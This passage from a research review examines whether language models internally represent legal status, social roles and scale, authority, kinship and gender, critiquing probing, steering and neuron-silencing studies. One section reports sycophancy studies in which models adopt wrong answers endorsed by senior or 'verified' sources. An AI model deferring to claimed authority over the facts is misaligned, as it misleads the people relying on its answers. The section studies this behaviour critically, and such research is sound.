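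Even the six institutional factors don't test whether a model tracks status. A passage counts as containing a nondisclosure agreement if it describes the defendant signing one, and the corpus includes no test of whether the agreement was binding. A probe that detects signatures would get a perfect score. Zhang and Ashley propose improving the corpus as a whole by writing contrasting passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording the same. In one suggested passage, someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

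### A valid contract and a void one

The same idea can separate a status from the conduct that usually creates it. In one imaginary country, a sale is void unless the buyer accepts in writing, and in another it is void unless the buyer accepts aloud. Mira offers to sell Tom her boat, and he accepts either by letter or by phone.

| | Tom accepts by letter | Tom accepts by phone |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires writing | valid | void |
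| The law requires speech | void | valid |

In each column, Mira and Tom do exactly the same things in both passages, but only one passage contains a contract. A word-counting classifier can't separate the valid passages from the void ones. Suppose that switching the law from speech to writing adds *r* to its score, and switching the phone to a letter adds *d*. Relative to the passage with speech and a phone, the valid passages score 0 and *r* + *d*, and the void ones score *r* and *d*. Whatever *r* and *d* are, the valid passages score higher in exactly half of the four comparisons (counting a tie as half), so the AUC is 0.5. A linear probe on averaged static word vectors also has an AUC of 0.5, provided the passages are equally long.

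In the valid passages the law and the acceptance match, so a model could still succeed just by associating *writing* with *letter*. Adding versions in which the law forbids a form of acceptance, so that a match makes the sale void, would prevent this shortcut from working.

A researcher could then train three probes on ordinary passages and run them on these. The probes would detect whether Tom accepted the offer, whether there is a valid contract, and whether Tom has to pay. Between the two passages in a column, the reading for acceptance should stay the same while the readings for contract and payment change. To separate the contract from the duty to pay, the researcher could add a passage in which Tom has already paid in full, so that the contract is still valid but he owes nothing.

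*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) includes among its test cases the Indian rule that a minor's agreement is void from the start. Indians generally come of age at 18, so changing a buyer's age from 17 to 18 changes the legal status, but changing it from 18 to 19 does not. A probe that responds equally to both changes is tracking the number rather than the legal status. This comparison follows the design of *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which tests legal AI both on changes that should alter the answer and on changes that should not. In its tests, existing legal models often responded to irrelevant changes and confused related legal elements.

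German consumer law offers pairs of cases in which the disputed clause is the same but its legal status can differ. Whether a clause is void can depend on whether one party is a consumer or both are businesses, and only a court can finally decide, according to the definition in Braun and Matthes's *AGB-DE* (2024), quoted in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Braun and Matthes therefore had legal experts review 3,764 clauses from consumer contracts and mark those they thought a consumer could successfully challenge. No system they tested exceeded an F1 score of 0.54 at finding the marked clauses. (F1 combines the share of flagged clauses that the experts had marked with the share of marked clauses that the system flagged, and a perfect score is 1.) The systems are old, the best known being GPT-3.5, and current models may do much better. But the low scores suggest that a clause's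 wording reveals less about its status here than in the trade-secret passages, which makes these clauses better material for testing whether a model represents legal status.

*PROSE* (2026) pairs Chinese criminal cases with counterfactual versions that add a fact clearing the defendant. Its checklist for reviewers would also suit contracts. The other material facts must stay the same, and the new fact must be legally sufficient and hold before or during the conduct, since a later event can't excuse a completed crime. The new fact must also fit naturally into the story, or a classifier could learn to spot the insertion.

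No published study appears to have run a test of this kind on a model's activations.

### What legal training changes

Further training on statutes and judgments might give a general model legal concepts it lacks. *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (Ho, 2024) compares the general model Mistral 7B with two versions of SaulLM-7B. SaulLM-7B's developers made the Base version by training Mistral 7B on another 30 billion tokens, mostly legislation and case law from the United States, the European Union and Britain. They then made the Instruct version by training the Base version to follow instructions, including legal ones.

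Ho studied attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word's activation in a layer draws on the other words. These models have 1,024 attention heads, each with its own pattern. In seven short legal texts, Ho marked the words that expressed a legal concept, such as a prohibited action or a condition, and measured how much of each head's attention went to them.

Legal training did not consistently increase attention to the legal concepts. In the Base version, the largest changes tended to be reductions for six of the seven texts. After instruction training, this was true of only three. For four of the seven concepts, the average change in a layer rarely exceeded one percentage point in either direction. Ho also plotted individual attention heads and found that legal training had adjusted Mistral's existing patterns without adding new ones that matched the legal concepts. In a text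 about *notice of retrenchment* (notice that a worker will lose their job), legal training changed one head's attention to *notice* and *of* but not to the pieces of *retrenchment*. It also weakened links to *notice* that had been strong in Mistral.

This evidence is thin, since the study used only one text per concept, and Ho calls it preliminary. Attention also shows where a model moves information from, but reveals little about what that information is. A model could represent a prohibition in the activation of a single word, such as *shall*, without attending to every word of the phrase a lawyer would underline. Still, the study is evidence against the simple view that training on a lot of legal text gives a model a visible new mechanism for each legal concept.

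### Neurons for legal questions

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, went further and intervened. They worked with seven open models and three sets of multiple-choice legal questions, from China, the United States and Switzerland. For comparison, they added tasks in mathematics, medicine, everyday physics and translation. A neuron here is a single number inside a layer's computation. They gave neuron *i*, with value *h*ᵢ, the score

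*A*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × ∂*P*/∂*h*ᵢ,

where *P* is the probability of the correct answer. The derivative says how fast *P* changes with the neuron, so the product estimates how much *P* would drop if the neuron were zero. They averaged this over training questions, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero, and tested the model on new questions.

Silencing the selected neurons cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the Chinese questions from 68.4% to 0.1%, while silencing the same number of random neurons left it at 66.5%. But 0.1% is too low to be explained by a loss of legal knowledge alone, because a model that could still pick an option would get some multiple-choice questions right by chance. On the everyday physics questions, which offer two options each, guessing would give about 50%, yet several models scored 0. The models had probably stopped producing usable answers.

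Some of the baselines are odd too. Qwen3-8B got 14.2% on the Swiss questions when intact and 43.6% with random neurons silenced. Silencing random neurons is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of Swiss law, so the scores must depend heavily on something else, perhaps on whether the answer was in the expected format. Comparing only the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, before and after silencing, would avoid much of this problem.

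The number of neurons that mattered for all seven tasks ranged from none in GPT-OSS-20B to 2,055 of the 5,570 selected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In five models, the neurons for the three legal tasks overlapped relatively heavily, although the questions came from different legal systems and were partly in different languages. In three of the models, silencing the neurons for one legal task also tended to lower performance on the other two, though Onami and colleagues describe this tendency as weak.

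Onami and colleagues take this to suggest that some legal components span jurisdictions. That may be right, but other results in the paper weaken the case. In four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and everyday physics, so some of the sharing may come from answering multiple-choice questions. Once the neurons common to all seven tasks were excluded, silencing the remaining neurons for one task mostly affected only that task, which makes a large common core of law unlikely. Nor does a neuron's role in answering law exam questions show that it represents a legal concept such as a contract.

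### Obligation and permission

Most work on norms has studied what models write. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) had models classify sentences as deontic (expressing an obligation) or not. GPT-4o classified 2% of a set of everyday sentences as deontic, and 98% after Park and colleagues added expressions like *must* or *ought to*. The added expressions also affected people's judgments, but much less. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rating of obligation rose from 1.90 to 3.33 for people and from 0.10 to 4.90 for GPT-4o.

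GPT-4o would give the same answers whether it had no concept of obligation beyond a list of keywords or had a rich concept of obligation and a habit of judging sentences by their form. "You must take an umbrella" has the form of an obligation, even if nobody has a duty to carry one, so answering yes to a question about the sentence is defensible. Park and colleagues also found that negated forms such as *must not* had a similar effect, as would be expected from a model that understood prohibitions. But the bias persisted when they asked more directly about obligation, so the ambiguity of the question can't explain all of it.

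*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on two logically equivalent inferences, that if something is obligatory, it is permitted, and that if it isn't permitted, it isn't obligatory. Most of the models did worse on the first but tended to accept the second. Their written reasoning suggests that the test's phrasing explains at least part of this apparent gap in their logic. For example, GPT-4o refused to infer "You can choose to take care of your health" from "You must take care ..." because it took *can choose to* to mean that the matter was optional, as many English speakers would.

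For other inferences, the correct answer is disputed. For example, the models tended to accept that if someone must tell the truth, then they must tell the truth or lie. This inference is valid in standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of obligation, but most people find it absurd, and Ozeki and colleagues count it as an error.

Models also write about obligation differently from people. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted words such as *should*, *must* and *have to* in stories written from the same 150 prompts. Human writers used them 25.7 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.6 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate collection of personal advice and moral judgments, all eleven models used such words less often than people did. But the gap depends on the word and the genre. Averaged over a set of narratives and a set of questions and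 answers, models used *must* and *need to* slightly more often than people did. Hart and colleagues attribute the pattern to models learning largely from formal prose, where *have to* and *can't* are less common.

GPT-4o identifies an obligation wherever *must* appears, but seldom writes *should* in a story. These behaviours don't establish that its concept of obligation is too sensitive or not sensitive enough, because its answers also depend on the phrasing of the question, the expected format and habits from later training. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) showed in *Prompting from the bench* how much phrasing alone can matter. They asked 15 models whether insurance policies covered the losses in 138 scenarios, wording each question in nine ways, such as "yes or no" and "no or yes". These small changes could reverse a model's answer even though the policy and the loss were the same.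 Whether a model's answers are stable doesn't establish how well it represents coverage.

*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) measures how much similarity scores drop when a small edit reverses a sentence's legal force. Baral made 373 such edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, for example by replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may). On average, the original and edited sentences shared 93% of their words. Baral reports each drop as a percentage of the drop from an identical sentence to an unrelated one. Seven scores that compare vectors computed by language models dropped by only 2% to 4%, and a score based on counting shared words dropped by 8%. The score from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another dropped by 67%, though Baral cautions that such models see many contrasts like *must* and *may* in training, and that the study lacks a control with rewordings that preserve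 legal force.

The vectors may still encode the difference between a duty and a permission despite the low figures. An overall similarity score reflects everything in a sentence, and a single word may shift the vector only slightly. If that shift is always in the same direction, a probe could detect it. There appears to be no published probe for obligation or permission. A convincing one would train on sentences with *must* and *may* and test on *is under a duty to* and *is free to*. It would also need to ignore the *must* in "He must be home by now", which expresses a guess.

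### Citizenship, ownership, marriage and consent

There also appear to be no published studies that probe language models for the concepts of citizenship, ownership, marriage or consent. The closest work examines what models infer about their users. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not for any legal status.

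Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained linear probes on two models' activations from real conversations to predict facts that users had reported about themselves, including marital status. Across all the attributes, the best F1 scores were only around 0.4 with every category included and around 0.7 with two equally common categories. They also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, directly. It scored 0.583 on marital status, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.593. These results are very little evidence about whether models represent marriage, because a model can understand marriage without being able to tell whether a user is married. Someone who asks a chatbot for travel tips, for example, may leave no clue.

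The design for contracts carries over to these four concepts because each has cases that separate the status from its usual signs. A couple may exchange vows before someone with no authority to marry them. A person may live, work and pay taxes in a country for forty years without being a citizen. A thief may keep and use a bicycle that someone else owns. Consent differs somewhat because it depends on a person's state of mind as well as on rules, but the same spoken *yes* can be consent when given freely and not under threat.

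## Social roles, scale and authority

A social role is a position that comes with expected conduct and often with powers. For example, a judge who rules that a contract is void settles the matter for the parties, at least until an appeal, whereas a law professor may reach the same conclusion for better reasons without affecting the contract. *Belief in Authority* (2026), a study of authority in groups of language models, uses French's 1959 account of "legitimate power", which is influence over people who accept that someone has the right to direct them and feel obliged to comply. French's examples include judges and foremen.

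A social role is distinct from a personality, a writing style and the associations of an occupation word. A judge may be patient or irritable, a teenager can write like a judge without being able to sentence anyone, and the word *nurse* has associations, including with gender, that aren't part of the position. Asking a model to answer "as a judge" may change all four at once, so a direction found in the model's activations this way could reflect any of them.

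Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied roles and traits separately. They had three models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) play 275 characters, including an editor, a ghost and a hive, and averaged the activations for each. They then computed the principal components of these averages, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the averages vary along them. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, which resemble the Assistant, a chatbot's default persona. The second component distinguished collective from individual characters in Qwen and Llama, and informal from systematic roles in Gemma.

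### The Granularity Axis

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, looked directly for a representation of social scale in language models. They chose 75 roles, 15 at each of five levels of scale, and had models answer 240 questions in each role under five differently worded prompts, which gave 90,000 responses per model. They averaged the activations over each role's responses to get one vector per role. The Granularity Axis is the average vector for roles at levels 4 and 5 minus the average for roles at levels 1 and 2, leaving out level 3.

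| Level | Examples | Average position, Qwen3-8B | Average position, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual | worried parent, grieving widow | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| 2. Group or community | community organiser, school board member | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| 3. Organisation | hospital administrator, union president | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| 4. Institution | central bank governor, constitutional court justice | 22.6 | 3.2 |
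| 5. Nation or beyond | head of state, World Bank president | 23.3 | 3.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, the axis had a cosine similarity of 0.972 with the first principal component of the 75 role vectors, and that component accounted for 52.6% of the variance. Computing the component requires no level labels, so scale (or something closely tied to it) was the main way these roles differed. The corresponding figures were 0.960 and 42.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, and, in two larger models, 0.981 and 46.0% in Qwen3-32B and 0.963 and 31.2% in Llama-3.1-70B.

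Scale probably came first largely because Qin and colleagues picked roles that differ in scale. Lu and colleagues did not, and they found something like scale only in second place and only in two of three models. The steps between levels are very uneven. Nearly half the distance from level 1 to level 5 lies between levels 1 and 2 (46% in Qwen3-8B and 49% in Llama-3.1-8B), and only about 3% lies between levels 4 and 5. Level 1 consists largely of people with private troubles, such as a tenant facing eviction, while most level 2 roles involve leading or coordinating something. The axis may therefore separate private from public concerns as much as small from large.

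Five raters who had not seen the original levels or the results sorted the 75 roles into levels again from their descriptions. All five agreed on 55 of the roles, and their agreement coefficient was 0.961, where 1 is perfect. Their median rating matched the original level for 66 roles (88%) and was one level higher for the other nine. All four models still ordered the levels correctly under the new labels.

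The agreement is less surprising because the descriptions often state the scale outright. For example, the neighbourhood association leader "thinks about a few hundred households", and the central bank governor's decisions "affect millions of economic actors". All five prompt templates included these descriptions, and three also named the level. The order held under the two that did not name it. Qin and colleagues do not report how well word counts or static word vectors would order the descriptions, so it is unclear how much the models add beyond the wording.

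### Holding the answer fixed

A central bank governor's answers contain different words from a worried parent's, and this difference alone could explain the axis. To test this, Qin and colleagues gave the two 8B models the same answer under every role prompt. The axis they rebuilt from the resulting activations still ordered the roles well, with rank correlations of 0.934 in Qwen and 0.964 in Llama. The role prompt therefore affects how the models process later text, even when that text is identical.

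Qin and colleagues ran a stricter experiment using matched descriptions in eight domains, such as healthcare and housing. Each series ran from one person deciding about their own needs to a national authority coordinating policy. Separate instructions set the actor's tone to neutral or urgent and the language to ordinary or formal. The researchers built the axis from seven domains and tested it on the eighth. The table gives the share of the remaining variation that scale accounted for, after controlling for tone and domain.

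| Where they read the activations | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| End of the role prompt | 0.937 | 0.743 |
| End of the question | 0.553 | 0.381 |
| Just before the answer | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| During the answer | 0.036 | 0.153 |

Some of this fall is expected because the role prompt comes before the question, so activations at the end of the prompt can't vary from question to question, while those during the answer can. Averages over many answers also stayed close to the right order. But with a share of 0.036, the level is almost no help in predicting where any one answer falls on the axis. During the answer, the instruction to use formal language also moved activations along the axis, about as far as going up 2.1 levels in Qwen or 2.5 in Llama.

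With the real labels, the roles' positions on the original axis had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with their levels in both 8B models. Qin and colleagues then shuffled the labels 20,000 times and rebuilt the axis each time. About 13% of the shuffles in Qwen and 7% in Llama gave a correlation at least as high as the real labels did. This is because 60 of the 75 roles help to define the axis, and in thousands of dimensions some direction can put almost any 60 points roughly in order. The separation between levels 4 and 5 was also no better than chance.

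Two other results are harder to attribute to the method, and they are better evidence for an ordered difference among the roles than the high rank correlations. Only about one shuffle in a thousand aligned as well with the first principal component. Level 3 also fell between the two ends by a wider margin than in about 98% of shuffles in Qwen and over 99% in Llama.

### Steering towards larger scales

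Qin and colleagues also added four times the axis to the 8B models' activations while the models wrote replies. A judge model rated the replies from 1 (personal and local) to 5 (institutional and systemic). On 12 questions about individual problems, such as how one renter should respond to a sudden rent increase, the average rating rose from 2.00 to 3.17 in Llama and from 2.17 to 2.67 in Qwen. Random directions and the Assistant Axis didn't produce the same shifts. On 40 broader policy questions, Qwen already scored 4.90, so its rating had little room to rise.

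Subtracting the axis lowered Llama's score on the policy questions from 4.53 to 3.13, but the judge marked 42.5% of those replies as degraded. People also compared replies steered in opposite directions, without knowing which was which. They picked the expected reply as larger in scale 64% of the time for Qwen on policy questions and 90% of the time for Llama.

A small test at higher strengths casts doubt on the ratings. When Qin and colleagues added twelve times the axis to Llama's activations, the judge marked all ten replies as degraded but still gave every one the top score for scale. In one example at a higher strength, the output was little more than words such as *strategies* and *policies*. The judge seems to give high scores for bureaucratic vocabulary, at least in broken text. Another limitation is that the rubric covers abstraction, impersonal voice and long-term planning, but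 not what the speaker has the power to do.

### A village judge and a celebrity

The Granularity Axis could track a role's institutional powers, the number of people the role affects, or only how general the language is. These mostly go together in the 75 roles, but two roles outside the set would separate them: a village judge, who can make binding decisions for a few people, and a celebrity with a global audience, who can't make binding decisions for anyone.

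| | Local reach | Global reach |
|---|---|---|
| Formal powers | village judge | judge at the International Court of Justice |
| No formal powers | village storyteller | celebrity |

An axis that tracks a role's powers would place a village judge above a celebrity, while one that tracks how many people the role reaches would place the celebrity higher. If the axis tracks how general the subject of the talk is, the celebrity should be placed higher when talking about world hunger than about breakfast.

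Powers are the least likely of the three, because Qin and colleagues left authority and prestige out of their criteria for the levels. Level 5 includes a geopolitical strategist and a civilisational risk analyst, who only analyse and advise, while an elected school board member is at level 2. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that scale is still correlated with authority, institutional vocabulary, abstraction and time horizon.

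Lu and colleagues' results hint that neither formal powers nor audience size explains the order of roles along the second component in Qwen3-32B, though that component may differ from the Granularity Axis. *Influencer* was one of the five roles nearest the individual end, although an influencer may have millions of followers. *Swarm* and *hive*, which hold no office, were at the collective end. The order might instead reflect whether a role speaks as *I* or *we*.

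A cleaner test for powers would compare a judge the day before retirement with the same judge the day after. The judge's knowledge, personality and style would be the same, but a ruling made after retirement would have no legal force. This change should appear along a direction that tracks powers, but not along one that tracks scale or style.

### Rank and expertise

Research on authority in language models has mostly tested whether a model changes its answer when someone endorses a different one. This is closer to believing a physician's diagnosis because physicians usually know more about illness than to obeying a judge's ruling because of the judge's office.

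Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models multiple-choice medical questions with a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician favoured a wrong answer. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people regardless of the facts.) The models chose the suggested answer more often when the person was more senior. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B.

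For each of the four people, Joswin and colleagues averaged how the hint changed the model's activations. One principal component accounted for 91.0% of the variance among the four resulting vectors in Gemma and 81.9% in Qwen, with the physician at one end and the other three people clustered at the opposite end. The researchers also calculated a "knowledge direction", the difference between the average activations for questions the model got right without a hint and for those it got wrong. The four vectors were nearly perpendicular to this direction, with cosine similarities between −0.15 and 0.15. Joswin and colleagues conclude that models encode authority and factual knowledge largely independently.

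This evidence is weak. Four points vary in at most three dimensions, and if one is far from the others, the first component will mostly capture whatever makes that point different. Nearly perpendicular directions are also expected by chance, since two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

Even a firm result would not separate rank from expertise, because the knowledge direction concerns the model's knowledge, not the speaker's. Comparing the four people doesn't separate them either, since a physician both outranks a student and knows more medicine. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), an earlier study by two of the same authors, found the same pattern in mathematics and law, but expertise also rises with rank in its ladders, such as the one from first-year law students to senior legal counsel.

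The shared direction also had little effect on behaviour. Adding the average vector for the physician's hint changed at most 7% of answers, no more than a random vector did. Adding each question's own vector reproduced 63% to 82% of the changes the hint had caused, probably because that vector also carries the letter of the answer the hint favoured, and averaging over questions removes this information.

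Joswin and colleagues argue that institutional rank matters more to models than competence. They cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which describing people as beginner, intermediate or advanced made a difference of at most 4.4%. But that study also had people state their own expertise and often paired them with unrelated subjects, so rank may not explain the contrast. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), pairs of models could revise their ratings after seeing each other's, and rank alone had little effect. When the weaker model had the higher status, both gave way in about 75% of trials, so neither model dominated the other.

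Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, did find an averaged direction that changes answers, using newer and larger models. They computed it by averaging the difference between activations with and without a note that a "verified source" endorsed an answer. Adding this direction to prompts that mentioned no source turned between 16% and 59% of correct answers into wrong ones in four model families, but had no reliable effect in a fifth, Gemma-4. They also fitted one direction for wrong answers endorsed by a source and another for wrong answers endorsed by a user who claimed to be an expert. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the source by 70 percentage points and with the user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42.

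So models can process an endorsement differently depending on who makes it. But Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that these directions also capture the presence of an endorsement. The results show that credibility has more than one component, but they provide little evidence about rank, because neither a verified source nor a self-described expert holds an office. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) argues that a single scale of authority is also inadequate when a model must decide between people with competing claims, because an occupation label then conveys more than credibility.

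Rank matters most when saying something can make it true. A chairman can adjourn a meeting by declaring it adjourned, but a better-informed attendee can't. A model that distinguishes rank from expertise should defer to the chairman on whether the meeting is over and to a pharmacologist on whether a drug is safe. If removing one direction affected only the first kind of answer and removing another affected only the second, that would be good evidence that the model represents rank and expertise separately. None of these studies included questions that an office-holder can settle by declaring the answer.

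### Roles that imply each other

Some roles exist only in relation to another role. An employer must have an employee, and if Alice is Beth's mother, Beth is Alice's child. Kinship is the best-studied case.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (a different Qin), gave 11 models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about relationships the text had not stated. The larger models usually answered correctly, even when random strings of letters replaced the names. Inside the models, the activation for a person was roughly a sum:

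*a*(name, position) ≈ *u*(name) + *v*(position),

where the position is a place in this particular family tree. To test this, they put one name in two positions and subtracted one activation from the other, which cancels the name and leaves the difference between the positions. Adding that difference to one person's activation and subtracting it from another's made the models answer as if the two had swapped places.

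The models mostly stored each stated relationship as a link between two positions. They used one set of internal entries to get from a name to its position, and another to get from a position back to its name. Qin, Cohen and Reddy edited only the entries that led from Alice's position to her name. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter, because it could still find Alice's position from her name, but it named Daisy instead of Alice as Beth's mother. No single family tree fits both answers. The researchers found a similar organisation for age comparisons and biological networks, so this is a general way of keeping track of relations rather than a concept of kinship.

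Models have more trouble reversing a relationship they learned in training than one given in the prompt. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), a model trained on who was whose husband scored zero when asked who was whose wife. Adding specially constructed training examples raised this to nearly 50%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) points out that such failures could come from the order in which models generate words, rather than from a failure to learn that relations such as *father* and *son* are inverses.

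Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained small models from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out who the fathers and mothers were, though the other facts implied it. Every model learned the training facts perfectly, but only some worked out the missing ones. Kim and colleagues compared one that did with one that didn't, by fitting a matrix *M* for each relation so that the score

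*s*ᵀ*Mo*

was high when the relation held between two people with activations *s* and *o*. Since *s*ᵀ*Mo* = *o*ᵀ*M*ᵀ*s*, flipping the matrix for *husband* across its diagonal should give a matrix for *wife*. This worked in the successful model, where the fitted matrices picked out the right relative over 95% of the time in the middle layers, compared with a third by guessing. The other model had no such structure. A model can therefore learn every stated fact about husbands and wives without learning that each role implies the other.

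The four models in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) also solved kinship problems more often when the problems used ordinary terms than when they used invented terms with explicit definitions, although the logic was the same. Together with the results for random names, this suggests that models can easily place unfamiliar people in a family but rely partly on what they have learned about words like *aunt*.

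The evidence on professional roles is less clear. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared five professions using six items for each, such as doctor, patient, clinic, illness, treatment and prescription. They took the difference between the model's representations of every two items in a profession, then tested whether these differences were related to one another in the same way across professions. The patterns matched better than chance for only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions in Gemma-2-2B, and for 2 or 3 in two larger models. The same method found clear matches between words for war and words for argument. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions were too similar overall for the method to isolate the analogy.

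Their data also show some similarity between corresponding differences, such as doctor to patient and lawyer to client. The average cosine similarity was 0.33 to 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B, while 95% of random pairings gave less than about 0.2. But only one of the 15 differences for each profession connects two roles. Most of the others connect a person with a place, a document or an event, so the average may mainly reflect those broader distinctions.

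There appear to be no published studies of how models internally represent employer and employee, or landlord and tenant. Kinship is an imperfect substitute because employment depends on a legal relationship, whereas a biological mother is a mother whether or not anyone recognises it. A test prompt could say that an employment contract has ended but the former employee still comes to the office every day. If a model represents the paired roles, its internal readings for *employer* and *employee* should both fall, even though the daily routine is the same.

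## Gender and other categories of people

Nothing settles a person's gender as clearly as an employment contract settles whether someone is an employee. Gender involves an official record, a social role and a cluster of bodily traits. Studies of language models add further meanings because they have to find gender in text. The table lists five things that "gender" refers to in these studies, and three cases in which they do not match.

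| What "gender" refers to | A male nurse named David | A ship called "she" | A nonbinary person named Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical gender of the noun in Spanish | masculine (*enfermero*) | masculine (*barco*) | feminine (*persona*) |
| Pronoun in English | *he* | *she* | often *they* |
| Gender of most people with the name | male | that of the ship's namesake, if any | female |
| Stereotype | female, from the job | female, from nautical tradition | depends on the rest of the text |
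| Identity | man | none | nonbinary |

A probe trained on pronouns would group the ship with women, and a probe trained on occupational stereotypes would group David with women. Both could score highly on new text similar to their training text, so a high score does not show which row of the table a probe measures.

Some studies look for the gender of the writer rather than of people mentioned in the text. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) trained probes on several early models to predict whether a man or a woman had written a passage. With RoBERTa-large, the average F1 score was 81% for Facebook posts by public figures but only 57% for posts by members of Congress. The score was probably lower for Congress because the probe relied on topics and style, which reveal less about the writer's gender in formal writing.

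### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues found a gender direction in static word vectors. They compared paired words such as *she* and *he* and took the direction along which the pairs differed most. Words for occupations also varied along it, with *nurse* towards *she* and *engineer* towards *he*. To reduce this bias, they removed the gender component from words that should be neutral. If *g* is the direction, with length 1, and *h* is a word's vector, the new vector is

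*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*g*)*g*,

which scores zero along *g*.

Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that removing a gender direction from word embeddings hid the bias without eliminating it. *Nurse* was no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it was still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*, and a classifier could still separate words with feminine stereotypes from words with masculine ones. Part of the stereotype lay in the similarities between occupations, which removing one direction hardly changes.

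An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, applied the older method to four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used nine pairs of gendered words, leaving out *Mary* and *John* so they could test the direction on names. For each word they collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences, copied each one with the word swapped for its partner, and averaged the activations. The first principal component of the differences accounted for 32% to 42% of the variance.

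They then used each name's position along this direction to predict whether most Americans with that name are women. Across 470 names, the accuracy was 68% to 81%, compared with 47% to 56% for a random direction. A direction built from words like *she* and *he* therefore also works for names, though imperfectly.

An and colleagues also conclude that the direction preserves the gender information in the activations, because a classifier that read the full activations did about equally well (66% to 77%). But the full-activation classifier evidently had too few examples, with only about 329 names to learn from and thousands of numbers for each. In two of the models, it did worse than a classifier given just the one number for gender, even though that number can be calculated from the full activation. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show how much information the direction misses.

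### A male nurse

An and colleagues next gave the models prompts that stated a person's name and occupation and asked whether the person was male or female. The name appeared both before and after the occupation. When mostly women do the occupation, the name's activation tended to be further towards the female end the second time, and the model became more likely to answer "female". Mostly male occupations had the opposite effect. In three of the four models, clearly masculine or feminine names were less affected than ambiguous ones.

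This pattern could come from prejudice, but sound statistical reasoning would also produce it. The occupations came from Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies in which 90.9% of the nurses are women. If men and women are equally common overall, learning that someone is a nurse multiplies the odds that they are a woman by 0.909/0.091, or about 10. This raises the probability from 50% to 91% for a name that women and men share equally, but only from 1% to about 9% for a name whose bearers are 1% female. The gender direction may therefore represent the model's estimate of gender from all the available cues, including what is usually true of nurses. But once a text states that David is a man, his job is no longer evidence about his gender, and a reading that still moved towards the female end would reflect the stereotype.

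Names also affected the models' guesses about occupations. An and colleagues took biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the names and pronouns, and inserted each of the 470 names, producing more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Llama-3.1-8B identified dietitians correctly more often when they had feminine names (a correlation of 0.68 between a name's femininity and the share of correct answers) and pastors more often when they had masculine names (−0.55).

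The gender direction only partly accounts for this. For each occupation, An and colleagues measured how closely a name's position along the direction tracked the probability of the correct answer. Where this link was stronger, the answers tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. But the measure missed the bias for nurses and journalists and wrongly indicated one for physicians and accountants. An and colleagues changed the names but did not steer the model along the direction, so the names may have affected the answers through something other than the gender direction.

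A model should treat *woman*, which implies a gender, differently from *nurse*, which only suggests one. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested whether these two kinds of association depend on different parts of a model. It looked for circuits, which are sets of connections that are enough to reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for inferring gender from stereotypes (as in "the nurturing person") fully reproduced the model's performance at inferring gender from pronouns.

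Veloso and Schütze silenced the 50 neurons that mattered most for the stereotyped predictions. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the correct answer to factual prompts also fell, from 91% to 80%. They conclude that stereotyped and factual gender are "severely entangled" and warn that this intervention would look successful in a test that measured only bias.

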